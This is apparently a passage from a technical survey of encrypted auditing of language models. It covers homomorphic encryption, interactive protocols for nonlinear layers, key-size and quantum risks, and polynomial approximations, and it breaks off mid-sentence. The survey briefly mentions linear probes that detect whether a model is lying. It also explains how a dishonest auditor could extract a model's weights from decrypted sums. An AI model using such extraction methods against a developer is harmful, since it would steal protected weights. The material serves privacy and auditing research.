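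Researchers sometimes change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen list of numbers, a steering vector, to its activations. They also use linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations to detect, for example, whether the model is lying. Both work on encrypted activations if the auditor knows the vector or the probe. However, decrypting a probe's score reveals a little about the model's weights.

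| Operation | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Add an encrypted bias or a residual | Multiplies the two ciphertexts |
| Add a known number k to an activation | Multiplies the ciphertext by 1 + kn |
| Apply a known linear probe | Raises each activation's ciphertext to its coefficient and multiplies the results |
| Average activations over several tokens | Multiplies the ciphertexts and divides after decryption |
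| Subtract one encrypted checkpoint from another | Multiplies each ciphertext by the inverse of its counterpart |

A probe needs a different coefficient for each activation, but raising a packed ciphertext to a power multiplies every slot by the same number. The developer can instead send its share of each activation in a separate ciphertext, which takes about 2 MB for the 4,096 activations at one position in Llama-3.1-8B.

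Checkpoints are versions of a model saved at different times. If the developer encrypts two of them under the same key, the auditor can subtract one from the other to get the encrypted change in every weight. The auditor can also apply one layer's encrypted changes to a known input to get the encrypted change in that layer's output. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses addition in a similar way. Several organisations each train a Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to detect tampered measurements from a power grid. They encrypt their weights with Paillier, and a cloud server adds the encrypted weights together without reading them.

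Some steps that look nonlinear are linear once training is over. Wang and colleagues point out that batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, uses fixed numbers when the model runs, so the developer can merge it into a neighbouring layer. Llama-3.1-8B divides its activations by a quantity computed from those activations, which is nonlinear, but the developer can still merge the fixed multipliers that follow into the next matrix before encryption. The model also records each token's position by rotating pairs of activations through known angles, which is a linear operation.

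The auditor can't compute the size, or norm, of a list of encrypted numbers, because that requires squaring them. It also can't test whether two encrypted weights are equal. It can subtract one from the other, but it would then have to recognise an encryption of 0, and under the residuosity assumption nobody can do that efficiently without the factors of n. An auditor with two encrypted checkpoints can therefore compute the encrypted difference between them, but it needs the developer to decrypt something to find out whether they differ.

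### Key size and the progress of factoring

How long the weights stay secret depends mainly on how long it takes someone to factor n. The best guide to this is RSA, an older and much more widely used encryption system that also relies on a public product of two secret primes. A method that factors a 2048-bit RSA key would also factor a 2048-bit Paillier key.

Ordinary computers are still far from doing this, though the record has risen quickly. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number later that month, with help from Claude. It took about 30 GPU-years, or 30 years of work by one graphics processor. The site attributes these records to moving existing software onto graphics processors, with no new mathematics.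 It extrapolates that a 2048-bit number would take about a trillion GPU-years.

Official guidance is nevertheless moving away from these keys. *Is RSA broken?* notes that the US standards agency NIST will deprecate RSA keys of every size after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already specified keys of at least 3072 bits for sensitive government systems, according to Hurst (2026) in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*.

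In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that unreleased models at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

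Most of the public clues point to elliptic curves, a different branch of cryptography. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's recommendations that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's older guidance already favoured the algorithms that Valsorda thinks survived. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that RSA is unaffected. But in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discovery and told people to assume it covers RSA too.

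Paillier is probably unaffected, but this conclusion rests on inference and second-hand reports. A developer with a valuable model has good reason to wait for the details before giving anyone an encrypted copy.

### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer could factor n using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. In 2019 Gidney and Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit n would take about 20 million physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) lowered the estimate to less than one million, with a running time of less than a week.

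Estimates from 2026 are lower still, though they assume different kinds of hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) reduces the number to about 100,000 qubits with more efficient error correction. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates between 67,000 and 102,000 for a machine built from individual atoms. The 10,000 in its title does not apply to RSA-2048. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates about 23,000 qubits of a superconducting type and 3.14 days. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) reduces the time to 13.5 hours with 51,703 qubits of a similar type.

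Nobody has built such a machine, and the largest number that *Is RSA broken?* lists as factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware is 21. The estimates also depend on favourable assumptions. The figure of 23,000 assumes that one of the two main types of qubit error never happens, and it rises to about 45,000 without that assumption. Ivezic (2026) objects in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's calculation assumes a chip with no defective qubits.

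A longer key gives little protection against a quantum computer. In Gidney and Ekerå's design, the number of error-corrected qubits grows in proportion to the length of the key, and the number of operations grows with the cube of the length. Breaking a 3072-bit key therefore takes about 1.5 times as many qubits and 3.4 times as many operations as breaking a 2048-bit key. Anyone who could build a machine to break the shorter key could probably build one to break the longer key soon after.

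### Why the developer cannot take the weights back

Organisations normally replace ageing encryption. The *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) from the CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review reported breaks, recommends designing systems so that a weak scheme can be swapped out quickly. This protects future messages but not ciphertexts that someone already has.

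An encrypted copy of Llama-3.1-8B with 21 weights per ciphertext would fit on an ordinary portable drive. The auditor may promise to delete it after the audit, but the developer can't confirm that no copies remain. The NSA warns, and Valsorda stresses, that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. Sending the encrypted model over a connection with post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers, would stop outsiders from collecting it in transit. It would not protect the model from the auditor or anyone who breaks into the auditor's systems.

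The developer therefore has to consider how long the weights need to stay secret. A commercial model may be worth little to competitors after a few years, when better ones are available. Age matters less for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the information could still be dangerous. Encrypted test questions are less of a problem, because the auditor can retire them and write new ones.

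## Handling nonlinear steps by interaction with the developer

After a linear layer, one party holds an encrypted weighted sum that only the other party can decrypt, so both have to take part in the nonlinear step that follows.

The party with the private key can decrypt the sums and apply the function itself. Alternatively, it can decrypt sums that the other party has multiplied by secret random numbers. The two parties can also split each sum into additive shares and run a separate protocol on the shares, so that neither sees the sum. These approaches differ mainly in how much the decrypted numbers reveal about the weights.

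### Letting the key holder apply the function

*A Privacy Preserving Protocol for Neural-Network-Based Computation* (Barni, Orlandi and Piva, 2006) describes the oldest protocol. It encrypts the inputs, so in an audit the auditor would hold the private key. As in the DNA model described earlier, the key holder decrypts each layer's weighted sums, applies the nonlinear function and returns the encrypted results. Each nonlinear layer takes one round, with one message each way. A stronger version also hides which function the network uses.

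For a model with one layer and an invertible function, this reveals nothing extra. Joye and Petitcolas point out that anyone with the output of a sigmoid, the function used in logistic regression, can compute the sum from it. In a deeper network, however, the auditor sees thousands of intermediate sums that it could not have computed from the final output.

Those sums quickly expose the weights. Piva, Orlandi and colleagues describe the simplest attack in *Enhancing Privacy in Remote Data Classification*. If the auditor sends an input with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, the sum equals the weight in that position. N such inputs, one for each position, reveal a row of N weights.

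An honest auditor could do much the same with ordinary prompts, using the regression described earlier, where each decrypted sum gives one linear equation in the weights. Recovering a row of 4,096 weights in Llama-3.1-8B takes 4,096 independent equations, and each token gives one equation for every row. About 3,000 words of text would be enough to recover most of the model's matrices, and about 11,000 words to recover the matrices with 14,336 inputs.

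A dishonest auditor could be more direct and return a 1 and a string of zeros in the middle of the network instead of the true activations. *Oblivious Neural Network Computing via Homomorphic Encryption* (Orlandi, Piva and Barni, 2007) pays particular attention to users who feed in false data like this.

Piva and colleagues try to make the decrypted sums less useful to the auditor. The developer flips the sign of each sum with probability one half, so the auditor learns nothing from the signs. The developer can still recover the correct result because the sigmoid function g satisfies g(−a) = 1 − g(a). Suppose a sum is 2, and the developer flips its sign and sends −2. The auditor returns an encryption of g(−2), which is 0.119. The developer subtracts this from 1 under encryption and gets an encryption of 0.881, the correct value of g(2).

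The same trick works for ReLU, because ReLU(a) = a + ReLU(−a), and the developer already holds an encryption of a. It also works for SiLU, the smoother function that Llama-3.1-8B uses in place of ReLU.

The auditor can still see the size of each sum. To obscure the sizes, the developer adds decoy neurons, where a neuron is a single output of a layer together with its nonlinear function. The decoys have random weights, and no real neuron uses their results. The developer also shuffles the neurons before every run, so the auditor gets a mix of real and meaningless sizes and learns only an upper limit on the number of real neurons.

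Piva and colleagues tested this on two tiny networks with a 1024-bit key. One had 12 hidden neurons (those between the input and the output) and distinguished sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks. For each classification, the client and server exchanged 153 kB when the network had five times as many neurons as it needed, and 579 kB when it had 25 times as many. The running time grew in proportion to the number of neurons. The client did more work than the server because encrypting and decrypting took longer than computing the weighted sums.

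They accept that each run reveals a little, but expect the shuffling to stop a user from combining what it learns in different runs. This seems optimistic. An auditor that submits two nearly identical inputs gets two nearly identical collections of sizes in different orders. It can match the sums by size and see how each one changed.

*GELU-Net*, a 2018 system by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, lets several clients train a shared model. The server doesn't disguise the weighted sums, so each client decrypts its own in full with its own key. The researchers calculate that a client could extract a model with m neurons per layer after m + 2 training steps, so the server switches to another client before then and may return to the first one later.

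That limit would have to be stricter in an audit. The weights stay fixed during an audit, unlike in training, so the auditor can combine equations from separate sessions. The developer would have to cap the whole audit of Llama-3.1-8B at about 4,000 tokens, which is far too few for a serious test.

Still, interaction can be fast. Sending a value to the client, decrypting it, applying the function and encrypting the result took 8.9 milliseconds. Replacing the function with squaring under fully homomorphic encryption took 90.6 milliseconds. On LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues needed 85.5 seconds per image, against 3,010 seconds for the fully homomorphic version. Accuracy was also higher, at 98.9% against 96.7%, because the client applied the exact function. The time per image fell to 47.5 seconds when both parties ran in the same cloud, and rose to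 126.7 seconds when one was in the cloud and the other on a local machine.

### Blinding by multiplication

The developer can hide more by multiplying each sum by a secret random number before the auditor decrypts it. Orlandi and colleagues used positive random numbers, which leave the sign of each sum visible, as Liu, Juuti and colleagues point out in *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations*. *Popcorn*, the Paillier-only system of Wang and colleagues, starts from the same idea and adds protection in stages. The auditor again holds the private key.

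In version one, the developer has an encryption of x and picks a random positive number τ. It raises the ciphertext to the power τ, which gives an encryption of τx, and sends it to the auditor. The auditor decrypts it and returns an encryption of τx if τx is positive, or of 0 otherwise. The developer then divides by τ by raising the returned ciphertext to the power of τ's inverse modulo n, which gives an encryption of ReLU(x). The auditor learns whether x is positive, negative or zero.

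The second version also lets τ be negative. When τ is negative, the auditor keeps the values it should have discarded, and vice versa. The developer corrects this by computing x − y/τ, where y is the number the auditor returned. The table shows the calculation for τ = −7. The developer does its part under encryption, so it sees neither x nor the result.

| x | Auditor decrypts | Auditor returns an encryption of | Developer's result |
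|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −42 | 0 | 6 − 0/(−7) = 6 |
| −6 | 42 | 42 | −6 − 42/(−7) = 0 |

A zero is still recognizable, because multiplying it by τ leaves it at zero. In version three, the developer shuffles the values in each layer and adds decoys, some of which are zero. The auditor then can't tell which real values are zero or how many of them are.

The same protocol handles max pooling, a common step in image classifiers that keeps only the largest value in each small group. The larger of two numbers x and z is z + ReLU(x − z), so finding it requires only the ReLU of their difference. Taking the maximum before applying ReLU gives the same answer as the usual order, and for a group of four values it cuts the number of comparisons from seven to four.

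The auditor can distinguish the blinded values from random numbers under any mask that makes the protocol work, contrary to what Wang and colleagues say. If τ can be any number up to n that shares no factor with n, the blinded value of almost any x is random, but its sign is random too, so the auditor can't reliably tell whether x is positive. With the toy key, where n = 35 and the numbers from 18 to 34 represent negatives, x = 6 and τ = 4 give a product of 24, which represents −11. The auditor returns an encryption of 0, and the developer ends up with 0 instead of 6.

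To avoid this, the developer must keep τ small enough that the size of τx never reaches half of n. But then the product reveals something about x. For example, if τ is at most 1,000 and the auditor sees 4,500, x must be at least 5. Joye and Petitcolas found the same weakness in a similar protocol of their own. They warn that a user may be able to tell very large sums from very small ones, and advise using the protocol with care.

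The factors of x leak too. Suppose the auditor runs the same prompt twice, and the developer blinds x = 6 by multiplying it by −7 the first time and 10 the second. The auditor sees −42 and 60, whose greatest common divisor is 6. In general, the greatest common divisor of two blinded copies of x is the size of x multiplied by the greatest common divisor of the two masks. Two large random masks have no common factor about 61% of the time, in which case two runs reveal the size of x exactly. With three runs, the chance rises to 83%.

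Because the values are shuffled, the auditor has to work out which ones belong together. This should be easy, since the sums usually have many digits after the developer has scaled them to whole numbers, and two unrelated values rarely share a large factor. If the developer makes new decoys for each run, the decoys will have no match, and the auditor can discard them.

If the developer encrypts the weights instead, the auditor blinds the values and the developer decrypts them, so the leak reveals information about the auditor's prompts. Joye and Petitcolas considered this variant, which needs only one ciphertext and a one-bit reply per comparison, but didn't pursue it because of the leak.

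They also give a slower protocol with a security proof. The party that holds the encrypted sum blinds it by adding a random number instead of multiplying it by a random number. The two parties then compare the blinded total with the random number under encryption, one binary digit at a time. Each party gets a single random-looking bit, and the two bits together give the sign of the sum. For a network with 30 neurons per layer and a 2048-bit key, they estimate that ReLU takes about 3.4 MB of traffic per layer with this protocol, compared with 60 kB with their multiplicative one.

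*Popcorn*'s main advantage is also low traffic. Wang and colleagues used a 2048-bit key and compressed each network as described earlier. A network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, took 84.5 seconds and 78.4 MB of traffic per picture. AlexNet and VGG, two larger networks for full-sized photographs, were much slower.

| Network | Time per picture | Traffic | Accuracy |
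|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 84.5 seconds | 78.4 MB | 81.7% |
| AlexNet | 29.9 minutes | 561 MB | 79.3% |
| VGG | 568 minutes | 7,392 MB | 90.1% |

Restricting every weight to +1 or −1 reduced the time to 9.9 minutes for AlexNet and 115 minutes for VGG, because the developer then only had to add and subtract. Accuracy fell by 1.2 and 2.9 percentage points, respectively. A developer wouldn't normally change its model this much for an audit, and if it did, the results would apply to a different model.

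### Splitting the values into shares

With additive shares, neither party sees a weighted sum, even in blinded form. Liu and colleagues built MiniONN on such shares. Its server encrypts the weights and the client computes on them, so the protocol fits the arrangement in which the weights are encrypted and the developer holds the private key.

The auditor holds one share of an activation x, called a, and the developer holds the other, called d, so that x = a + d. For example, suppose a linear layer has a single weight W = 3 and the activation is x = 10, which the parties hold as a = 4 and d = 6.

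1. The auditor picks a random number s, here 50. From its encrypted copy of W, it computes an encryption of Wa + s, which is 3 × 4 + 50 = 62, and sends it to the developer.
2. The developer decrypts it and gets 62. It can't work out a, because it doesn't know s.
3. The developer computes Wd = 3 × 6 = 18 with its readable weight and adds it. It now holds 80.
4. The auditor keeps −50 as its own share.

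The two shares sum to 30, the correct value of 3 × 10. In a real protocol, s would be much larger, and each party would hold a share of every output in the layer.

### Applying ReLU with a garbled circuit

The parties now have to apply ReLU to the sum of 80 and −50 without showing each other these numbers. Liu and colleagues use a garbled circuit, a technique that Andrew Yao developed in the 1980s. It lets two parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output.

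The parties first write the function as a circuit of logic gates, each of which takes one or two bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. One party, the garbler, assigns two random labels to every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it prepares a small encrypted table in which each possible pair of input labels decrypts the correct output label.

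The other party, the evaluator, receives the tables and one label for each input wire. It decrypts one entry in each table until it reaches the output. The labels are random, so the evaluator doesn't know which bits they stand for.

The evaluator also needs labels for its own input bits, but it can't reveal those bits to the garbler. It gets the labels by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which one party offers two messages and the other receives the one it chooses. The sender doesn't learn which one the receiver chose, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message.

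For ReLU, the circuit adds the two shares, replaces a negative total with zero, and subtracts a new random number that the auditor supplies. If the total is 30 and the random number is 17, the developer receives 30 − 17 = 13 and the auditor keeps 17. The parties start the next layer with these two shares. If the total were −30, the developer would receive 0 − 17 = −17. The developer doesn't know the random number, so it can't learn anything about the activation from either result. After the last layer, the developer sends its share of the answer to the auditor, and only the auditor can combine the two shares.

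The circuit can also do the rounding that Paillier can't. Liu and colleagues remove each linear layer's extra scale factor by dropping the lowest binary digits inside the circuit. They approximate curved functions such as the sigmoid with a series of straight lines. In a small language model, this raised the prediction error only from 4.74 to 4.76 on a standard measure.

### Why the ciphertext needs fresh randomness

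A returned ciphertext needs a fresh mask, or it can reveal the numbers used as exponents, which here are the auditor's shares. With the toy key, suppose the developer encrypted W = 3 as 683 using the random number 2. To multiply the weight by 4, the auditor raises 683 to the power 4, which also turns the random number into 2⁴ = 16. If the auditor then adds s by multiplying by 1 + sn, the random number stays 16.

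Joye and Petitcolas give a decryption method whose first step recovers the random number from the ciphertext. The developer would get 16 and, knowing it had used 2, conclude that the auditor's share was 4. The size of s would make no difference. With a row of 4,096 weights, the developer couldn't work out each share so easily, but it could still check guesses.

To prevent this, the auditor encrypts s with a fresh random number of its own and multiplies the two ciphertexts. The developer then learns only Wa + s.

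### Doing the encrypted work before the test

In the weights-encrypted version, none of the encrypted arithmetic depends on the prompts. The auditor chooses its shares at random, so it can choose them for every layer and token before writing any prompts. It can then compute the encryptions of Wa + s and send them to the developer, which decrypts them and stores the results.

At test time, the auditor subtracts its prepared share from each real input and sends the difference, d, to the developer. The developer multiplies d by its unencrypted weights and adds the stored result. In later layers, the auditor's prepared share is the random number that the garbled circuit subtracts. The test itself requires only ordinary arithmetic and the garbled circuits.

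For Llama-3.1-8B, the auditor would still need about 2.2 core-hours of encrypted arithmetic per token, but it could do this work in the weeks before the audit. The parties would have to agree in advance on the maximum number of tokens. The developer needs to send the encrypted weights only once, but the auditor can't reuse its shares. If it used the same a for two different activations, the developer could subtract one d from the other and learn the difference between the activations.

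Liu and colleagues measured the two phases separately. The LSTM in the table is a small language model of an older kind, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

| Network | Preparation | Test | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.6 seconds | 5.7 seconds | 658 MB |
| CIFAR-10 | 472 seconds | 72 seconds | 9,272 MB |
| LSTM language model | 13.9 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 561 MB |

The preparation times don't apply to Paillier, because Liu and colleagues used YASHE, an encryption scheme that packs 4,096 numbers into a ciphertext and can multiply each by a different number in one operation. Paillier can also do the preparation, but it has to multiply every number in a packed ciphertext by the same number. The choice of scheme has little effect on the test phase, where the circuits take most of the time.

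Using fewer nonlinear steps therefore helps a great deal. When Liu and colleagues shrank the digit network to use a quarter as many ReLUs, traffic in the test phase fell from 637 MB to 159 MB, and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.4%. This helps someone designing a new service, but an auditor has to test the model as it is.

### Using shares with encrypted prompts

*SwaNN*, by Tillem and colleagues, uses additive shares when the prompts are encrypted and the auditor holds the key. The developer computes a linear layer and gets its encrypted output x. It adds a random number r under encryption and sends the result to the auditor, which decrypts it to get x + r. The parties use x + r and r to make additive shares of x, then apply the nonlinear function to the shares. They then blind the result, and the auditor encrypts it so that the developer can compute the next layer.

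The random number must be much longer than the value it hides, as with the blinding of packed slots. Tillem and colleagues prove that if the random number is long enough and both parties follow the protocol, neither learns anything useful from this exchange.

To compute ReLU, the auditor and the developer split each binary digit into two random-looking bits, one for each party, and evaluate a circuit together. They must exchange messages at each successive level of AND gates, so this method takes more rounds than a garbled circuit, which slows the audit if the parties are far apart.

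Some nonlinear steps need only Paillier and a single round. Suppose the developer holds an encryption of x = 3 and wants an encryption of x². It adds r = 10, and the auditor decrypts 13, squares it and returns an encryption of 169. Since (x + r)² = x² + 2rx + r², the developer then subtracts 2 × 10 × 3 = 60 and 10² = 100, which it can do under encryption because it knows r. The result is an encryption of 9.

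The same method can multiply two different activations, which language models do constantly. The auditor sees only numbers with large random masks added, so the method doesn't leak factors the way multiplicative blinding does.

Tillem and colleagues tried both methods on a digit network that uses squares in place of ReLU. Using Paillier throughout took 27 seconds and 0.5 MB per image. Using shares for the squares reduced the time to 10 seconds but increased the data to 1.6 MB.

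### Comparing leakage, rounds and traffic

*Popcorn*, MiniONN and *SwaNN* all ran the same digit-reading network, which has two convolutional layers, two max-pooling steps and 10,340 ReLUs. The last two columns of the table give the results for that network. Piva and colleagues tested other networks, as did Zhang and colleagues.

| Protocol | Who holds the key | What the decrypted numbers reveal | Rounds per ReLU layer | Time | Traffic |
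|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Auditor | Every weighted sum | 1 | – | – |
| Piva and colleagues | Auditor | The sizes of the sums, mixed with decoys | 1 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Auditor | Clues to the sizes and factors of the sums | 1 | 5.7 s | 10.5 MB |
| Tillem and colleagues | Auditor | Practically nothing | Several, depending on the circuit | 61.2 s | 228 MB |
| Liu and colleagues | Developer | Nothing | A small fixed number | 9.3 s | 658 MB |

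The times are only a rough guide, because the researchers used different computers and Wang and colleagues had removed 90% of the network's weights. Traffic can be compared more fairly. *Popcorn* sends one 512-byte ciphertext each way for each ReLU, or about 1 kB in total. These ciphertexts make up nearly all of its 10.5 MB of traffic. MiniONN exchanges about 64 kB per ReLU, including the traffic for max pooling.

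All five protocols reveal something about the model's structure. *Popcorn* shows the auditor the number of layers and the number of activations in each. MiniONN also reveals the size of each matrix and the type of every operation. Liu and colleagues consider this acceptable because researchers usually publish such details, though many AI developers now keep them secret. A developer could add dummy layers to disguise the structure, but each one would require more computation.

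A developer that wants to keep its weights secret can't let the auditor decrypt the sums, and multiplicative blinding is too weak against an auditor that can repeat its prompts. The remaining option is additive shares, using MiniONN's design when the weights are encrypted and *SwaNN*'s when the prompts are. Both designs assume semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol, so neither would stop a developer from falsifying its shares.

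## Replacing nonlinear steps with polynomials

Additive shares keep the weighted sums secret, but the two parties have to exchange messages at every nonlinear step. Many designs avoid this by replacing the nonlinear function with a polynomial, a formula such as x²/16 + x/2 + 1/2 that contains only additions and multiplications. If the encryption scheme allows both operations on encrypted values, the computing party can run the whole network alone. Paillier doesn't allow two encrypted values to be multiplied together, so the computing party can't compute even x² from an encrypted x.

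### Approximating ReLU

The polynomial x²/16 + x/2 + 1/2 is the closest quadratic to ReLU between −8 and 8. Its error is at most 0.5 on that interval but grows quickly outside it.

| x | ReLU(x) | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0 | 575.5 |
| −8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 675.5 |

A single value outside the interval can ruin the final output. If 675.5 goes through the same polynomial in the next layer, the result is 28,857, whereas ReLU in both layers would still give 100. *PAPER* (2025), a design for encrypted image classifiers, calls such values "escaping activations."

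A wider interval is safer but makes the approximation worse. Widening it to [−80, 80] raises the largest error of the best quadratic from 0.5 to 5. To restore the accuracy, the designer needs a polynomial of higher degree (one with higher powers of x), which takes more multiplications.

*CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016), the best-known early system, avoided the problem by training a network from the start with the polynomial x² as its activation function. The network read handwritten digits with 99% accuracy and made about 59,000 predictions per hour on one PC by processing 4,096 images at once. A batch took nearly five minutes, including encryption and decryption, and a single image would have taken about as long. *CryptoDL* (2017) raised the accuracy to 99.52% by training with low-degree polynomials that resemble the usual activation functions more closely.

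An auditor can't retrain the developer's model, so it needs polynomials that work with the existing weights.

### Squaring with the developer's help

Squaring an encrypted number means multiplying two encrypted numbers, so the private-key holder has to help, as in the protocol of Tillem and colleagues. When the weights are encrypted, the developer holds the key. If the auditor has an encryption of x = 5 and blinds it by adding r = 9, the developer decrypts the result to get 14 and returns an encryption of 14² = 196. The auditor then subtracts 2rx = 90 and r² = 81 under encryption to get an encryption of x² = 25.

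Higher powers don't need extra rounds. The developer can return an encryption of 14³ = 2,744 in the same message. The auditor, which has encryptions of x and x², subtracts 3rx² = 675, 3r²x = 1,215 and r³ = 729 to get an encryption of 125, the cube of 5. Each further power adds one ciphertext to the message.

A square therefore takes about 1 kB of traffic, compared with about 64 kB for a ReLU in MiniONN. But the developer still has to take part in every nonlinear step, as it would with a garbled circuit, which can compute ReLU exactly. With Paillier, polynomials reduce traffic but make the results less faithful to the real model.

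### Why straight lines don't help

A straight line is easier to compute under Paillier than a higher-degree polynomial, because it needs only a multiplication by a known number and an addition. But an approximation made of several lines also requires knowing which line applies to the input. ReLU, for example, consists of two lines, x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The auditor can compute both under encryption, but it can't tell which one to use without knowing whether x is positive.

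MiniONN avoids this by choosing the line inside a garbled circuit. *CryptoGen* (2026), a system for generating text from encrypted prompts, also relies on interaction. It approximates GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, with a degree-4 polynomial between −3.2 and 3.2, and uses x above that range and 0 below it.

Choosing which piece applies to an input is difficult even with fully homomorphic encryption, because the comparison must also be approximated by a polynomial. *MOAI* (2026) raises this problem with NEXUS, an earlier system that splits GELU into pieces. *MOAI* also says that NEXUS covers too narrow a range for BERT-base, a small language model whose GELU inputs ran from −20 to 10 in the *MOAI* experiments.

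### Schemes that allow one multiplication

Some schemes can multiply two encrypted numbers, but only once. *Evaluating 2-DNF Formulas on Ciphertexts* (Boneh, Goh and Nissim, 2005) describes one that resembles Paillier. Its ciphertexts have the form g^m · h^r, where m is the plaintext and h^r is a random mask, and multiplying two of them adds their plaintexts, as in Paillier.

The extra ability comes from a pairing, a function e that takes two group elements and satisfies

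e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab).

Applying the pairing to two ciphertexts multiplies their plaintexts. The result belongs to a different mathematical group that has no pairing, so anyone can still add such results but can't multiply them again.

Decryption is also limited to small numbers. The key holder uses the private key to remove the mask, which leaves a known number raised to the power m, and then has to search for m. If m is at most T, the search takes about √T steps. The totals from an eight-bit linear layer need 28 bits and their squares need 56, so finding each square would take roughly 270 million steps.

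Catalano and Fiore (2014), in *Boosting Linearly-Homomorphic Encryption to Evaluate Degree-2 Functions on Encrypted Data*, add one multiplication to Paillier and similar schemes. They encrypt m as a pair, the readable number a = m − b and an encryption of b, where b is random. For example, 3 could become −7 with an encryption of 10, and 4 could become −2 with an encryption of 6. The product is

(a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂) = a₁a₂ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + b₁b₂ = 14 − 42 − 20 + 60 = 12.

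Each of the first three terms contains at most one encrypted number, so Paillier can compute their sum, −48, under encryption. The computing party sends the encrypted sum to the key holder along with the encryptions of 10 and 6. The key holder decrypts all three, multiplies 10 by 6, which Paillier cannot do under encryption, and adds the result to −48.

These leftover ciphertexts can't be merged, so they accumulate when the computing party adds many products. With a 2048-bit key, a sum of 4,096 squares would take 4,097 ciphertexts, or about 2.1 MB, instead of 512 bytes. Catalano and Fiore can avoid this growth by using two servers that don't communicate.

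The method is fast for short sums. According to the blog post *using linearly homomorphic encryption* (2015), a version based on a relative of Paillier handled up to ten products. Its encryption and arithmetic were at least 30 times faster than those of BGV, a fully homomorphic scheme, and its ciphertexts were 25 times shorter.

With encrypted prompts, one multiplication is enough to compute a linear layer, a squaring step and another linear layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 main layers, each with several nonlinear steps.

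### How fully homomorphic encryption works

Craig Gentry found the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009. In the later BFV and CKKS schemes, a ciphertext is a pair (c₀, c₁), and the holder of the secret key s decrypts it by computing c₀ + c₁s. The result is the plaintext multiplied by a large scale factor, plus a small random error called noise. Without the noise, an attacker who knew some of the plaintexts could find s with ordinary algebra.

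A toy version with s = 3 and a scale factor of 100 shows how multiplication works. The plaintext 5 becomes 500, and noise of 2 makes it 502. One possible ciphertext is (292, 70), because 292 + 70 × 3 = 502. The plaintext 4, with noise of −1, becomes 399, which could be encrypted as (249, 50). Anyone can multiply the two expressions without knowing s:

(292 + 70s)(249 + 50s) = 72,708 + 32,030s + 3,500s².

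The key holder substitutes s = 3 and gets 200,298. The product contains the scale factor twice, so the key holder divides by 100² to get 20.03, which rounds to 20.

In a real scheme, each part of the pair is a long polynomial whose coefficients are remainders after division by a very large number. Multiplying two such pairs gives three parts instead of two. *Faster CryptoNets* (Chou, Beal and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual remedy, relinearisation, which uses a published encryption of s² to reduce the three parts to two.

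Noise grows with each multiplication. In the toy version, squaring 20.03 gives 401.20, which rounds to 401 instead of 400. The important quantity is therefore the multiplicative depth, the number of multiplications that must happen in sequence. Computing x⁴ has a depth of two, because the server squares x and then squares the result. A polynomial of degree 23 has a depth of at least five.

The designer gives each fresh ciphertext a fixed number of levels, and every multiplication uses one up. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), which runs language models on encrypted prompts, uses up to 13 levels. When the levels run out, the server must refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping. This means carrying out the decryption procedure under encryption, which resets the noise but takes a lot of computation (Mann, Weinert and colleagues, *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*).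 A shallow network can avoid bootstrapping if the designer allows enough levels for the whole calculation.

BFV gives exact whole numbers as long as the noise stays below a threshold. CKKS treats the noise as a rounding error and returns approximate fractions, which suits neural networks. CKKS also packs tens of thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and can multiply each by a different number.

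These schemes rely on structured lattice problems, the family that the AI result of November 2026 concerned. A developer who used them instead of Paillier would trade one set of long-term risks for another.

### Approximating a language model

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces every nonlinear step in Llama-3-8B, which has the same dimensions as Llama-3.1-8B, with polynomials. The client encrypts the prompt, and the server computes on it under CKKS using unencrypted weights.

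SiLU needs a single polynomial in each layer. The polynomial's interval was chosen by running the model on sample text, recording the most extreme input to SiLU and adding a margin of 20%. Adding random errors to the unencrypted model then showed how much inaccuracy it could tolerate, which made it possible to reduce the average degree of the SiLU polynomials from 64 to 23.

Softmax is harder because it involves exponentials and division. A polynomial can approximate the exponential well only for a narrow range of scores, so Fan and colleagues shrink the scores first and then double them repeatedly using the identity

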